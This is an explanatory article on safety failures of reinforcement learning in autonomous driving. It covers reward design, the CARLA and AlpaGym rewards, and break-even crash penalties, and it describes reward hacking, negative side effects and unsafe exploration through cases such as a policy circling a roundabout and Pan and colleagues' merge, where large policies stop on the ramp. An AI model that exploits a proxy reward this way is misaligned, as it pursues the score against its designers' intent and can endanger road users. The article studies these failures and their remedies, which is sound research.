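# Safety failures of reinforcement learning in autonomous driving: reward hacking, negative side effects and unsafe exploration

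## How a car learns to drive by reinforcement learning, and three ways this goes wrong

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In autonomous driving, the program is a *policy*, a rule that takes the car's observations and outputs either a control command or a short planned path. Today the policy is almost always a neural network. RL appeals to engineers because a policy can learn from the consequences of its own driving, including mistakes that don't appear in any recording of human drivers. But a policy may also score well while driving badly, harm people the score doesn't account for, or do damage while it is still learning.

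### The training loop

Training runs in short time steps, commonly a tenth of a second each. At every step the policy receives an observation (camera images, say, or a list of nearby vehicles and their speeds) and picks an action for the *ego vehicle*, as engineers call the car that the policy controls. The world, nearly always a simulated one, moves on to its next state, and a piece of code returns a *reward*, a single number for how good that step was. The loop repeats until the drive ends. Adding up the rewards of one drive gives its *return*, and the purpose of training is to find the policy with the highest return on average:

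$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\sum$ adds the rewards from start to finish. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this total over all the drives the policy might have, since traffic varies and the policy picks its actions partly at random. $J(\pi)$ is therefore one number per policy. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that also multiplies each reward by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a collision ten seconds ahead counts about 37% as much as one now.

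The chip maker NVIDIA suggests starting with a deliberately simple reward in its tutorial for AlpaGym, an open-source framework for training driving models by RL in simulation. Progress has a weight of +1, any collision −10 and leaving the road −5, with a small deduction for distance from the path that a human driver took. If progress runs from 0 to 1 over a route, then leaving aside the small deduction, a clean, complete drive returns 1, and a drive that reaches the end but hits something returns −9.

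By default, AlpaGym improves the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which runs several drives from the same starting situation and compares their returns. If four drives return 1, 1, 0.6 and −9, their average is −1.6. GRPO adjusts the network so that the actions in the above-average drives become more probable and those in the below-average drive less so. It reinforces the sluggish drive that returned 0.6 almost as strongly as the two good ones, because the crash lowered the average so much. If all four had returned 1, the policy would have learned nothing from the comparison. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is common in routine scenes. The policy therefore has to vary its behaviour to improve, which means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Researchers call this *exploration*.

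### Why developers add RL after imitation

Most large driving models begin with *imitation learning* instead. Developers collect $N$ recorded observations $o_i$, each paired with what the human driver did, $y_i$, and train the policy to minimise the average difference $\ell$ between its output and the human's:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi(o_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This needs no reward and no crashes, and it produces fairly human-looking driving. But it can miss differences in driving quality. Yang and colleagues point out that two planned paths can lie equally far from the human's path while one is smooth and the other full of hard braking.

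The larger problem with imitation is that its formula averages over situations that a human driver reached, while the RL formula averages over drives that the policy itself produces. When a copied policy drives, a small steering error puts the car in a slightly unusual situation, where the recordings offer less guidance, so the next error tends to be larger. Errors compound until the car is in a situation that the recordings never show.

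*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 269 turns in simulators built from real driving logs, measured this drift directly. One leading model was placed at positions a human driver had passed through inside a junction. Its plan for the next two seconds left a one-metre corridor around the human path on only 2–3% of frames, compared with 12% when it drove on from its own positions. Small heading errors did most of the harm. Rotating the car by 4° at the junction entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, while shifting it sideways by 5 cm made almost no difference. A comparable shift occurs in traffic. According to *RoG-DAgger* (2026), the driving model SimLingo met much lower times to collision when it drove by itself than its training data had contained.

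Developers therefore use *post-training*, a later stage that refines a policy already learned by imitation. RL is one common form of it. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the imitation policy, so that the model keeps its human driving habits while it is trained to increase reward.

The drift argument supports training a policy on situations that its own driving leads to, but this can be done without a reward, so the argument is weaker support for RL than it first appears. In dataset aggregation (DAgger), the policy drives, and a human or software expert labels what it should have done in the situations it reached. Gao and colleagues started with an open-source lane-keeping model that passed 19% of turns in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's camera-realistic simulator. Training 5% of the model's parameters on driving logs raised the pass rate to 51%, and DAgger then raised it to 76%.

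RL frees the car from relying on an expert, but it requires many practice drives. In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher by RL in a low-compute simulator that draws no camera images, then had the teacher label the situations that a camera-based student reached. In a controlled comparison on simpler, image-free policies, this method matched direct RL with roughly a thousandth of the simulator interactions. It still requires trial and error to train the teacher, but this happens in the low-compute simulator.

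Some researchers train without human recordings and use *self-play*, in which copies of the policy drive the surrounding vehicles. In *TerraTransfer* (2026), one network controls every vehicle in the scene, so the traffic changes as the policy learns. According to Da Col and colleagues, self-play policies have lower infraction rates than human drivers in simulators that can run billions of steps. But a policy trained only among copies of itself may learn to expect unusual behavior from other vehicles. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a study of policies intended for the Estonian city of Tartu, found that the policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

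### Open loop, closed loop and traffic that reacts

In *open-loop evaluation*, a policy receives observations from a recorded moment and produces one plan, which a program scores. The plan does not affect the policy's next observation. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the policy drives in simulation and each action changes the next observation, so errors can accumulate as they would on a road.

The results can differ greatly. NAVSIM, now the main benchmark for driving models that plan directly from sensor data, scores four-second plans made from recorded moments. Gao and colleagues tested four released models whose plans succeeded on 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns under a strict rule. In closed loop, the same models passed only 9–68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88–100%. At-fault collisions with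 other vehicles made up only about a tenth of the models' failures, so traffic was not the main reason for them.

The other road users can be non-reactive or reactive. *Non-reactive traffic* repeats its recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the American robotaxi operator, describes such traffic as "completely indifferent to your actions". If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may drive into it. *Reactive traffic* responds to the ego vehicle, either by fixed rules or through a learned model of human driving.

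Simulated cars that react to other vehicles are not necessarily realistic. The usual rule-based choice, the Intelligent Driver Model, adjusts each car's speed to the vehicle in front but does not respond to anything approaching from the side. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the same planner in eight-second runs with rule-based, replayed and learned traffic. The rate of collisions with the ego vehicle was 2.33% among rule-based cars, 1.53% among replayed cars, which cannot react at all, and 1.45% among learned cars.

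Researchers use these labels inconsistently. Peng and colleagues list NAVSIM as closed-loop and another benchmark, Bench2Drive, as non-reactive. Yang and colleagues regard the original NAVSIM as open-loop, since the policy plans only once, and describe Bench2Drive's traffic as reactive. A claim that a policy does well "in closed loop" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what observations the policy received after its first action and whether other road users could react to it.

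### Where driving uses RL in 2026

Much of the work remains in simulation, where research groups train policies from scratch, often by self-play. The fastest route from simulation to products is post-training of large driving models. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents Alpamayo 2 Super, a 32-billion-parameter model that takes in camera views and produces both written reasoning and a planned path. It went through an RL stage after its initial training. Companies also report RL in systems already on the road. The Chinese supplier Momenta (2026) says that its R7 model, which is trained by RL inside a *world model* (a learned simulator that predicts how a scene would unfold), has entered mass production. More than 800,000 cars carry some version of Momenta's system. Tesla's release notes for version 14.3 of its supervised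 driving software, which Electrek reprinted in April 2026, list an upgraded RL stage of training, and Waymo mentions RL techniques in the onboard layer that checks planned paths. These are the companies' own descriptions, and we can't tell from them how much of a car's behaviour comes from RL.

### Reward hacking, negative side effects and unsafe exploration

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the source of the standard names for the three failures. It described five kinds of accident in machine learning, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example. One of the other two kinds, poor behaviour in conditions unlike those of training, is the general form of the drift problem. The differences between the three failures show up in an imagined trip, in which a car in training has to cross town from the railway station to the hospital. The car gets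 a reward for every metre it drives in the correct lane and a large penalty for collisions.

Halfway to the hospital, the car reaches a roundabout and keeps circling. Each lap adds another sixty metres of driving neatly in lane, so the return climbs until time runs out. This is *reward hacking*, which Amodei and colleagues define as an easy solution that formally maximises the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". In their example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes. Metres driven were a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for getting to the hospital, and optimising the policy for them increased the distance driven without getting the car there. Da Col and colleagues prevent this in their own reward by counting only the furthest point reached along the route, so a second lap would earn nothing.

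On another run the car does head for the hospital, but it cuts across a cycle lane to reach its turn, and a cyclist has to brake hard. There is no collision, so the car loses no reward. This is a *negative side effect*: harm to something the reward does not measure, caused while doing the task. The robot's equivalent is knocking over a vase because the direct path is quicker. Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective which covers only the task is implicitly indifferent to everything else, so a tiny gain on the task can be enough to justify a large disruption. Adding a penalty for knocking over vases addresses only that harm, and a car in a town can cause many others.

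Later, the car is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. It has never accepted a gap shorter than five seconds, but this time the random element in its choice of action sends it into a three-second gap. This is *unsafe exploration*, and the reward may not be at fault. It penalizes collisions severely, but only after they happen. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes this as a particular problem for driving, where nobody will accept crashes as a way to learn.

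Reward hacking and negative side effects come from a wrong objective, which Amodei and colleagues observe leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". With unlimited training, the car would only circle more smoothly, and the cyclist would still have to brake. The three-second gap is different, because with enough experience the policy would learn whether it was safe. A reckless experiment in a simulator also hurts no one, whereas a hack or side effect learned there remains in the finished policy when it is used on the road.

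A single event can belong to more than one class. Suppose that during training the car happens to edge into a cyclist's path, the cyclist brakes, and the road ahead clears. This is unsafe exploration because the car tried the manoeuvre without knowing what would happen, and it is also a negative side effect because the reward does not measure the harm to the cyclist. The manoeuvre increased the car's reward, so the next update makes it more likely. After a few thousand drives, the car may routinely push in front of cyclists because they give way. This is also reward hacking, because the car is earning its progress reward through behaviour that no designer wanted.

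Whether the policy learns this depends on whether the simulated cyclist reacts to the car. A non-reactive cyclist would follow its recorded path into the side of the car, and the policy would receive a collision penalty. A reactive cyclist brakes, so the policy receives the same reward as it would on a clear road.

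## How driving rewards are written and where they fail

Most driving rewards are weighted sums, calculated at every time step. Designers decide what should count, then write a formula and choose a weight for each term. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) catalogued the terms used in about 100 papers that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Collision penalties, speed terms and penalties for straying from the lane centre were among the most common. Terms can be *dense*, producing a number at every step, or *sparse*, producing one only when a particular event occurs.

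| Term | What the code measures | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Distance gained towards the destination | Dense | Efficiency |
| Goal | Arrival | Sparse | Completing the task |
| Speed | Gap between actual and desired speed | Dense | Efficiency |
| Collision | Contact with a vehicle, person or object | Sparse | Safety |
| Lane position | Sideways distance from the lane centre | Dense | Safety |
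| Comfort | Large steering commands, sudden changes in acceleration | Dense | Comfort |
| Rules | Red lights, stop signs and other violations | Dense | Safety |

The dense terms make learning practical. An untrained policy may crash thousands of times before it first reaches a destination, so a reward for arrival alone would give it almost nothing to learn from.

The weights matter as much as the terms. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the reward that CARLA's developers published with the simulator in 2017:

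$$r = \Delta d + \frac{\Delta v}{20} - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o) - \frac{\Delta c}{50{,}000}$$

Here $\Delta d$ is the number of metres gained along the route, $\Delta v$ is the change in speed in km/h, and $\Delta c$ is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. $\Delta s$ and $\Delta o$ are the changes in the share of the car that overlaps the pavement and the other lane, respectively. Wrecking the car completely lowers the reward by 0.00002 points, the same amount the car gains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre along the route.

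A crash lowers the return because it ends the drive, so the car earns no reward for the remaining metres. Knox and colleagues estimate that on a 1 km trip, a crash-free drive returns 1,003 and a drive that crashes halfway returns 501. But on the same assumptions, a crash in the last metre would return about 1,000.

Reward terms also affect what a policy attends to. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies with the same network design and training data but different rewards. The first reward penalized only collisions, driving off the road and running red lights. The second added small terms for progress and for staying on the route, and the third also covered comfort, speeding and short times to collision. The planned route received 7.1% of the network's attention under the first reward, 33.5% under the second and 16.4% under the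 third, though the 7.1% figure comes from only three scenarios.

### Reward shaping

Besides outcomes such as arriving or crashing, a reward function can score behavior that usually goes with good outcomes but isn't the purpose of the trip, such as driving in the middle of the lane. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. Designers are tempted to use it because much of what makes a drive good or bad becomes clear only at the end, when it is hard to work out which of several thousand actions deserves the credit.

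A hint can change which policy is best. Suppose arrival earns 100 points and, as a hint, every step in the lane centre earns 0.1. At ten steps a second, a five-minute trip earns 400 points, and a ten-minute trip over the same route earns 700. A policy that maximised this reward would drive slowly. Hints can also work against safety. One reward in Knox and colleagues' survey penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

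There are safe ways to give hints. The best known comes from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The designers give every situation $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, say a higher one the closer the car is to the lane centre, and pay only for changes in that score. Without discounting, the payments over a drive then cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

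The car loses as much shaping reward by drifting out of the lane as it gains by coming back, and it gains none by dawdling. If the designers also set $\Phi$ to zero at the end of every drive, the shaping reward adds the same total to every drive from a given start, so the best policy doesn't change.

It isn't always clear whether a reward term is a hint or part of the true objective. A penalty for fuel use could discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but Knox and colleagues count fuel as part of the true objective. People care what fuel costs, and with sensible weights a collision would far outweigh it. Another reward encouraged the car to keep right, which is the law in some US states and only a custom in others.

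### What Knox and colleagues found in 2021

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on RL for driving, published between 2017 and 2020, and examined 10 of them closely with help from their authors. They devised eight checks for reward functions. Four are for outright faults: unsafe shaping, ranking drives in an order people would reject, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes visible in the trained policy's behaviour. The other four are for warning signs: missing reward terms, redundant terms, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete published description of the reward.

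Thirteen of the 19 rewards used shaping, and two more arguably did. The team closely examined eight of those 13, and none separated its shaping hints from its true objective. Only one paper discussed the drawbacks of shaping. It reported that cars trained in a racing game missed the best line partly because the reward held them to the centre of the track.

For the ranking check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate both returns for nine rewards, and seven gave the car that crashed a higher return. One of the seven was the reward for the racing game, where a crash matters less. Another was the 2017 CARLA reward, which gave the car that crashed 501 points and the parked car 0.

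All eight author teams that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. They trained a policy, watched it drive and adjusted the weights until the driving looked right. Knox and colleagues object that this tunes the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training, and that its effects with other algorithms or training lengths are unknown. Trial and error may also explain why they found no spectacular loopholes, since designers would have noticed those and fixed the reward.

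These papers predate today's large driving models, but later reviews describe similar problems. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the rewards they reviewed added up their terms, which sets no priority when two terms conflict. Nine papers left out comfort. Some measured progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car could be rewarded for driving away from its destination. The simplest collision penalties were the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed, and no reward adapted to the car's surroundings, such as the weather or the type of road. Delavari and colleagues did not run Knox's checks, but the lane-centre penalties they found so common in 2025 count as reward shaping under Knox's definition.

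### How large a crash penalty has to be

Knox and colleagues also worked out how much risk each reward tolerates. Write $G$ for the return of a drive. A parked car gets $G(\text{idle})$ for certain. A car that sets out gets $G(\text{success})$ with probability $p$ and otherwise $G(\text{crash})$, where the crash comes halfway. The reward is indifferent between parking and driving when

$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

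Solving for the odds gives the number of successful trips per crash at this indifference point:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G(\text{idle}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{idle})}$$

The trip that ends in the crash adds half a trip length, so

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

A reward function might give 100 points for a completed 10 km trip, accrued evenly over the distance, and 0 for staying parked. A car that crashes halfway has earned 50 points and loses 100 as a penalty, so its return is −50. If a policy completes the trip with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway, its expected return equals that of a parked car when $p/(1-p) = 50/100$, or $p = 1/3$. On average, three such trips cover 20 km and include two crashes, which is one crash per 10 km. Any policy that crashes less often than this scores higher than a parked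 car.

When progress is rewarded evenly and parking earns nothing, driving and parking score equally if the average distance between crashes equals the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. Here, a penalty of 100 points and a reward of 10 points per kilometre give a break-even distance of 10 km. For driving to beat parking only if the car crashes less than once per 800,000 km, the penalty would have to be 8 million points, while a whole trip can earn only 100. NVIDIA's starter reward for AlpaGym gives +1 for a full route and −10 for a collision, so it breaks even at one crash per ten route lengths.

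Only two of the nine rewards scored parking above the halfway crash, and both allowed a great deal of risk. The reward for turning at a junction broke even at one crash every 0.11 km, and the reward for driving through crowds at one every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with a rough estimate of around 2,000 km per crash for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The distances look especially bad because the tasks were so short, only about 20 m for the junction, but the junction reward still broke even at about one crash for every five successful turns.

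A low crash penalty does not necessarily make the trained policy crash often, because a clean drive returned more than a crash under all nine rewards. The size of the penalty matters when driving faster raises the risk of a crash. Suppose a risky overtaking manoeuvre gains 1 point on the 10 km trip. With a penalty of 100, the manoeuvre raises the expected return only if its crash risk is below a threshold between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, depending on how much of the trip remains. With a penalty of 8 million, the threshold is about 1 in 8 million.

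Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every reward term in money, so that designers don't have to invent the weights. Governments already put prices on some outcomes. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million.

### Policies that refuse to move

Knox and colleagues accept that a crash penalty of 8 million can teach the car to stay parked. An untrained policy crashes on nearly every trip, so driving returns about −8 million and staying parked returns 0. Once the policy learns to stay parked, it no longer gathers the experience it needs to learn to drive.

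Some evidence seems to support the objection. In *DriveMind*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) compared their reward with 14 others in CARLA, using the same network design and training settings for all of them. Two of the 14 consisted only of a collision penalty. The policies trained with those two averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h and never completed a route successfully.

But those two rewards gave no credit for moving. A stationary car that hits nothing gets the highest possible return, whether the collision penalty is 1 point or 8 million, so the result shows the need for a progress term but doesn't test the effect of the penalty's size. Other rewards in the comparison also produced policies that barely moved. One rewarded progress and overtaking as well as safety, but its policy averaged 1.25 km/h and had no successes. Another, called LORD, used a vision-language model (an AI model that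 handles both images and text) to penalise undesirable scenes, and its policy drove at 0.17 km/h. The policy from a version of LORD with a speed term averaged 18.9 km/h and succeeded on 67% of routes.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues' penalties-only policy reached 96.7% accuracy on recorded traffic scenarios, against 97.4% for the fullest reward. This doesn't establish a counterexample, because each drive lasted at most eight seconds after a one-second replay of the original recording, which is too short to show whether a car would keep going. Two of the three drives that the researchers analysed in detail ended early in crashes.

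Many researchers deal with stalling through a rule outside the reward. Delavari and colleagues list 11 papers in which the drive ends if the car stands still too long, commonly 30 to 60 seconds. This helps only if ending the drive early reduces the policy's total reward, which it doesn't when the reward consists entirely of penalties.

Knox and colleagues offer two main replies to the objection. Developers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or they can begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. The second approach is a form of shaping, but it is temporary, so it does not affect which policy is best at the end. They also point out that a fixed penalty low enough to keep an unskilled policy moving will be far too low once the policy drives well.

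RL now usually starts from a competent policy trained by imitation learning, but this is probably not enough by itself. With a penalty of 8 million, a policy that crashes once per 10,000 km loses an average of 8,000 points per 10 km trip to crashes and earns at most 100, so it would still do better to park. Developers can use the break-even formula to raise the penalty in stages. At 10 points per kilometre, a policy that crashes every 1,000 km breaks even at a penalty of 10,000. If the developers set the penalty at 5,000, driving still scores higher than parking, and safer driving scores higher still. They can raise the penalty again when the crash rate has fallen.

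Learning would be hard in the last stages. At one crash per 800,000 km, a policy would complete 80,000 ten-kilometre trips between crashes on average, so it would almost never receive the penalty during training. When it did crash, the penalty would far outweigh all other differences between drives. Knox and colleagues (2021) left it to future work to show that a policy can learn from a reward that passes their checks.

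### Checking the reward before training

Abouelazm and colleagues found no automatic way to validate a driving reward. The only method they knew of was Knox's list of checks, which people apply by hand. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) automates part of the work. In model checking, a program explores every state that a mathematical model can reach and reports whether a stated property ever fails.

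Gu writes the reward as a *reward automaton*, which has a few modes and rules for switching between them. In the normal mode, separate totals for safety, progress and comfort all rise steadily. If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the automaton switches to a mode in which the safety total falls and the other two freeze, so the car can't earn progress by squeezing past. The designer can then use the model checker to test whether other rewards ever make up for unsafe behaviour. In Gu's tests, these queries found weights that let accumulated progress outweigh the punishment for unsafe situations. The queries ran before any training and took less than 20 seconds.

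The automaton also made learning faster. For one left turn at a junction, Gu used 20 practice drives to train with the automaton and 500 to train with an ordinary reward function. But when a safety shield blocked dangerous actions during training, both versions used 20. A single junction is also a very small test. The computing time for exhaustive search rises quickly, and in an earlier version of Gu's tool it grew exponentially with the length of the drive.

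More basically, a model checker tests only the properties that someone thinks to write down. In Gu's automaton, for example, a collision divides the safety total by a large number, such as 100. This is a heavy loss when the total is positive, but when the total is already negative, the division brings it closer to zero, so the collision improves the score. A query could catch this, but a designer who had thought of the query would probably have written a different rule. Checking also can't add a term that nobody included, such as one for the cyclist who has to brake.

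Abouelazm and colleagues propose replacing weights with a *rulebook*, which ranks rules by priority. Gains in comfort or progress then couldn't make up for a loss of safety. But a moving car is always at slightly more risk than a parked one, so if safety strictly came first, the car would never move. One driving system that ranks its goals strictly gives each goal a threshold for what counts as good enough. The designers have to choose these thresholds, so they still have to decide how much risk to accept.

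### Learning the reward from people or from other models

Designers can also train a model to produce the reward. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm looks for a reward that would explain recorded expert driving. In *preference learning*, people compare pairs of drives and a model learns to score the preferred one higher. This method uses comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two drives is better than to score each one.

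Rankings of drives do not settle how much risk to accept. Nearly everyone will prefer a parked car to a crash, but that preference is little help in deciding how many successful trips should outweigh one crash. Knox and colleagues add that developers would need to know the true objective to check whether a learned reward is right, and they were learning the reward because they didn't know it.

Vision-language models are a cheaper way to judge driving. In DriveMind, a model compares an overhead view of the scene with two descriptions, for example "the car is about to crash" and "no collisions occur", and the reward rises as the scene more closely matches the good one. A parked car also matches the good description, which may be part of the reason why four of the six rewards of this kind that Wasif and colleagues tested against DriveMind produced policies that averaged under 1 km/h. DriveMind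 itself averaged 19.4 km/h and succeeded on 97% of routes, but it also contains hand-written terms for speed, lane position, heading and stability. Without these terms it averaged 0.58 km/h and had no successes, while without the reward for matching descriptions it still averaged 17.6 km/h and succeeded on 67% of routes. The description reward therefore added a good deal to the hand-written terms but couldn't replace them.

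In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi EV, trained a fairly small model, with one billion parameters, to score planned paths. Its inputs are the front camera image, the car's motion, the navigation command and the proposed path. The training labels came from fixed rules and a larger vision-language model rather than from people. The rules scored collisions, progress, staying on the road and following the navigation command, while the larger model labelled whether a path ran a red light or crossed a solid line. The reward model therefore learned to reproduce the rules' scores and the larger model's outputs. But unlike the rules, once trained it can score a path without detailed labels of roads and vehicles.

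On 5,000 test samples, DriveReward agreed with the labels 97.6% of the time on traffic legality and 80.6% on collisions. General-purpose vision-language models without this training scored between 30% and 64% on collisions. Misjudging collisions on about one path in five is still a serious weakness in a reward, because RL pushes a policy towards whatever scores well, including unsafe paths that the model labels as safe. A larger crash penalty would not help with those paths, because it applies only when the model detects a crash.

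Even so, RL with the DriveReward model raised three driving policies' scores on PDMS, the main measure of the NAVSIM benchmark, by 1.2 to 1.6 points out of 100. The share of collision-free plans rose by one percentage point for one policy and hardly changed for the other two.

Knox and colleagues note that their checks also work on learned rewards. A developer can use the reward model to score a parked car, a successful trip and a trip that ends in a crash, then solve for $p$ as before.

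## How policies exploit gaps in rewards for traffic behaviour

A designer can test a reward by scoring a parked car, a good trip and a crash, but exploits tend to be drives that nobody thought of. Researchers therefore usually find them by training a policy and watching it. Two simulated experiments give enough detail to follow how this happens: a 2022 highway merge that researchers still use as a test case, and a 2026 attempt to train a policy for the streets of Tartu, Estonia.

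### Why larger networks stopped merging

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars joining a highway from a ramp. Most cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and an RL policy set the acceleration of the rest. The policy was meant to help traffic as a whole, and its true objective was a short average commute with gentle acceleration. In the training reward, Pan and colleagues replaced commute time with the average speed of all the cars, which seems nearly equivalent.

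They trained networks of many sizes on this reward. RL cars controlled by small networks merged and slowed the highway traffic slightly, while those controlled by large networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there. Average speed rose because the highway cars, which were far more numerous, no longer had to make room. Average commute time also rose because the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

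Both can rise, as a made-up example shows. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one RL car is on the ramp, each with 600 metres to go.

| | RL car merges | RL car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the nine highway cars | 24 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the RL car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed (the training reward) | 23.6 m/s | 27 m/s |
| Average travel time, five minutes in | 25.5 s | 48 s and rising |

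However long the RL car stands still, it takes only its own 20 m/s out of the total, while its travel time keeps growing. If $n$ highway cars each gain $\Delta$ in speed when the RL car stays out of their way, and the RL car would otherwise drive at speed $u$, then stopping raises the average whenever

$$n\Delta > u$$

Here $9 \times 6 = 54$, well above 20, and four highway cars would already be enough.

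*Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (2021) reports a similar result from an earlier merge experiment. A reward for average speed produced the fastest traffic of the three rewards tested, but fewer cars got through than with simulated human drivers alone. A reward for the flow of cars out of the road network raised both speed and throughput.

Above a certain network size, the policies switched suddenly from merging to blocking, and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. A developer who had tested only small networks would have had little warning. It isn't obvious why size should matter, since standing still takes less skill than merging. The networks were tiny by current standards (the trusted one for this task had a single hidden layer of four units), so we can't infer from the experiment at what size a modern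 driving model would find such an exploit.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort flawed rewards into three kinds. A reward with the *wrong weights* measures the right things in the wrong proportions, like the 2017 CARLA reward with its negligible crash penalty. A reward with the *wrong concept* measures something other than the goal, such as speed instead of commute time, or metres driven instead of reaching the hospital. A reward with the *wrong scope* measures the right thing in too few places. For example, monitoring speeds only on a city's highways may push congestion onto local streets.

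"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) tests four flawed rewards in simulated traffic. With three of them, behaviour changed suddenly as the policy networks grew, and the true reward fell. One of these rewards penalised lane changes too little, another measured speed instead of commute time, and the third counted speed only near the merge. The fourth penalised acceleration too little but didn't lower the true reward, so a flawed reward doesn't always produce an exploit.

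The researchers also tested programs that flag suspicious policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Given one acceptable and one harmful policy from the merging task that rewarded speed, three such detectors rated the harmful one as more suspicious 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Keeping the policy close to human driving

Average speed looked like a sensible reward because, in ordinary traffic, it rises as commutes get shorter. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found this correlation when the RL cars drive roughly as people do. It no longer holds once cars start to wait on the ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do.

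Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as human-like driving, under which the proxy reward and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. The merge meets this definition because the policy trained on average speed had a true reward of −57,380, compared with −2,280 for human-like driving.

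The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to train on the proxy minus a penalty for straying from the base policy:

$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}$$

Here $\tilde{R}$ is the proxy reward, and $\mu$ is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. $\chi^2$ measures how much these frequencies differ between the two policies, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A car waiting forever on a ramp is in a situation that the base policy almost never reaches, so the penalty becomes large. With this objective, the true reward rose to −1,150, which is better than human-like driving and close to the −930 of a policy trained on the true reward.

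Penalising only differences in actions, which is closer to what developers do in post-training, gave a score of −1,290 in the merge task. That is nearly as good, but the method did not improve on the base policy in two other tasks, controlling a pandemic and controlling a patient's blood sugar.

These results use the best penalty strength, and finding it required the true reward, which a developer normally doesn't have. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) raise this objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, and train the policy against the worst reward that has an assumed correlation with the proxy. Their policies did better than Laidlaw's under such worst-case rewards, in the merge and elsewhere, but the developer still has to guess how strong the correlation is.

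### Training a policy for Tartu

Laur Sisask, Ardi Tampuu and Tambet Matiisen of the University of Tartu hope to run a self-play policy on a real car in their city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026), they trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, including junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes. Each practice drive lasted 20 to 40 seconds and had 32 vehicles in a square 200 metres across, along with parked cars and pedestrians who followed fixed paths.

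A vehicle earned 0.25 points for each waypoint it reached. It lost up to 1 point for crossing the stop line at a red light. For hitting another vehicle or the road edge, it lost up to 1 point, plus more at higher speeds. Smaller terms covered comfort, lane position, direction and movement. The team varied most of the weights at random from vehicle to vehicle, so that the traffic included both careful and reckless drivers, and gave the policy each vehicle's weights as input. For testing, they set every weight to its maximum.

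Two small networks, each with about 600,000 parameters, trained for eight to ten days on a single processor. The one that drove better, a Transformer, gathered 57 years of driving experience in that time.

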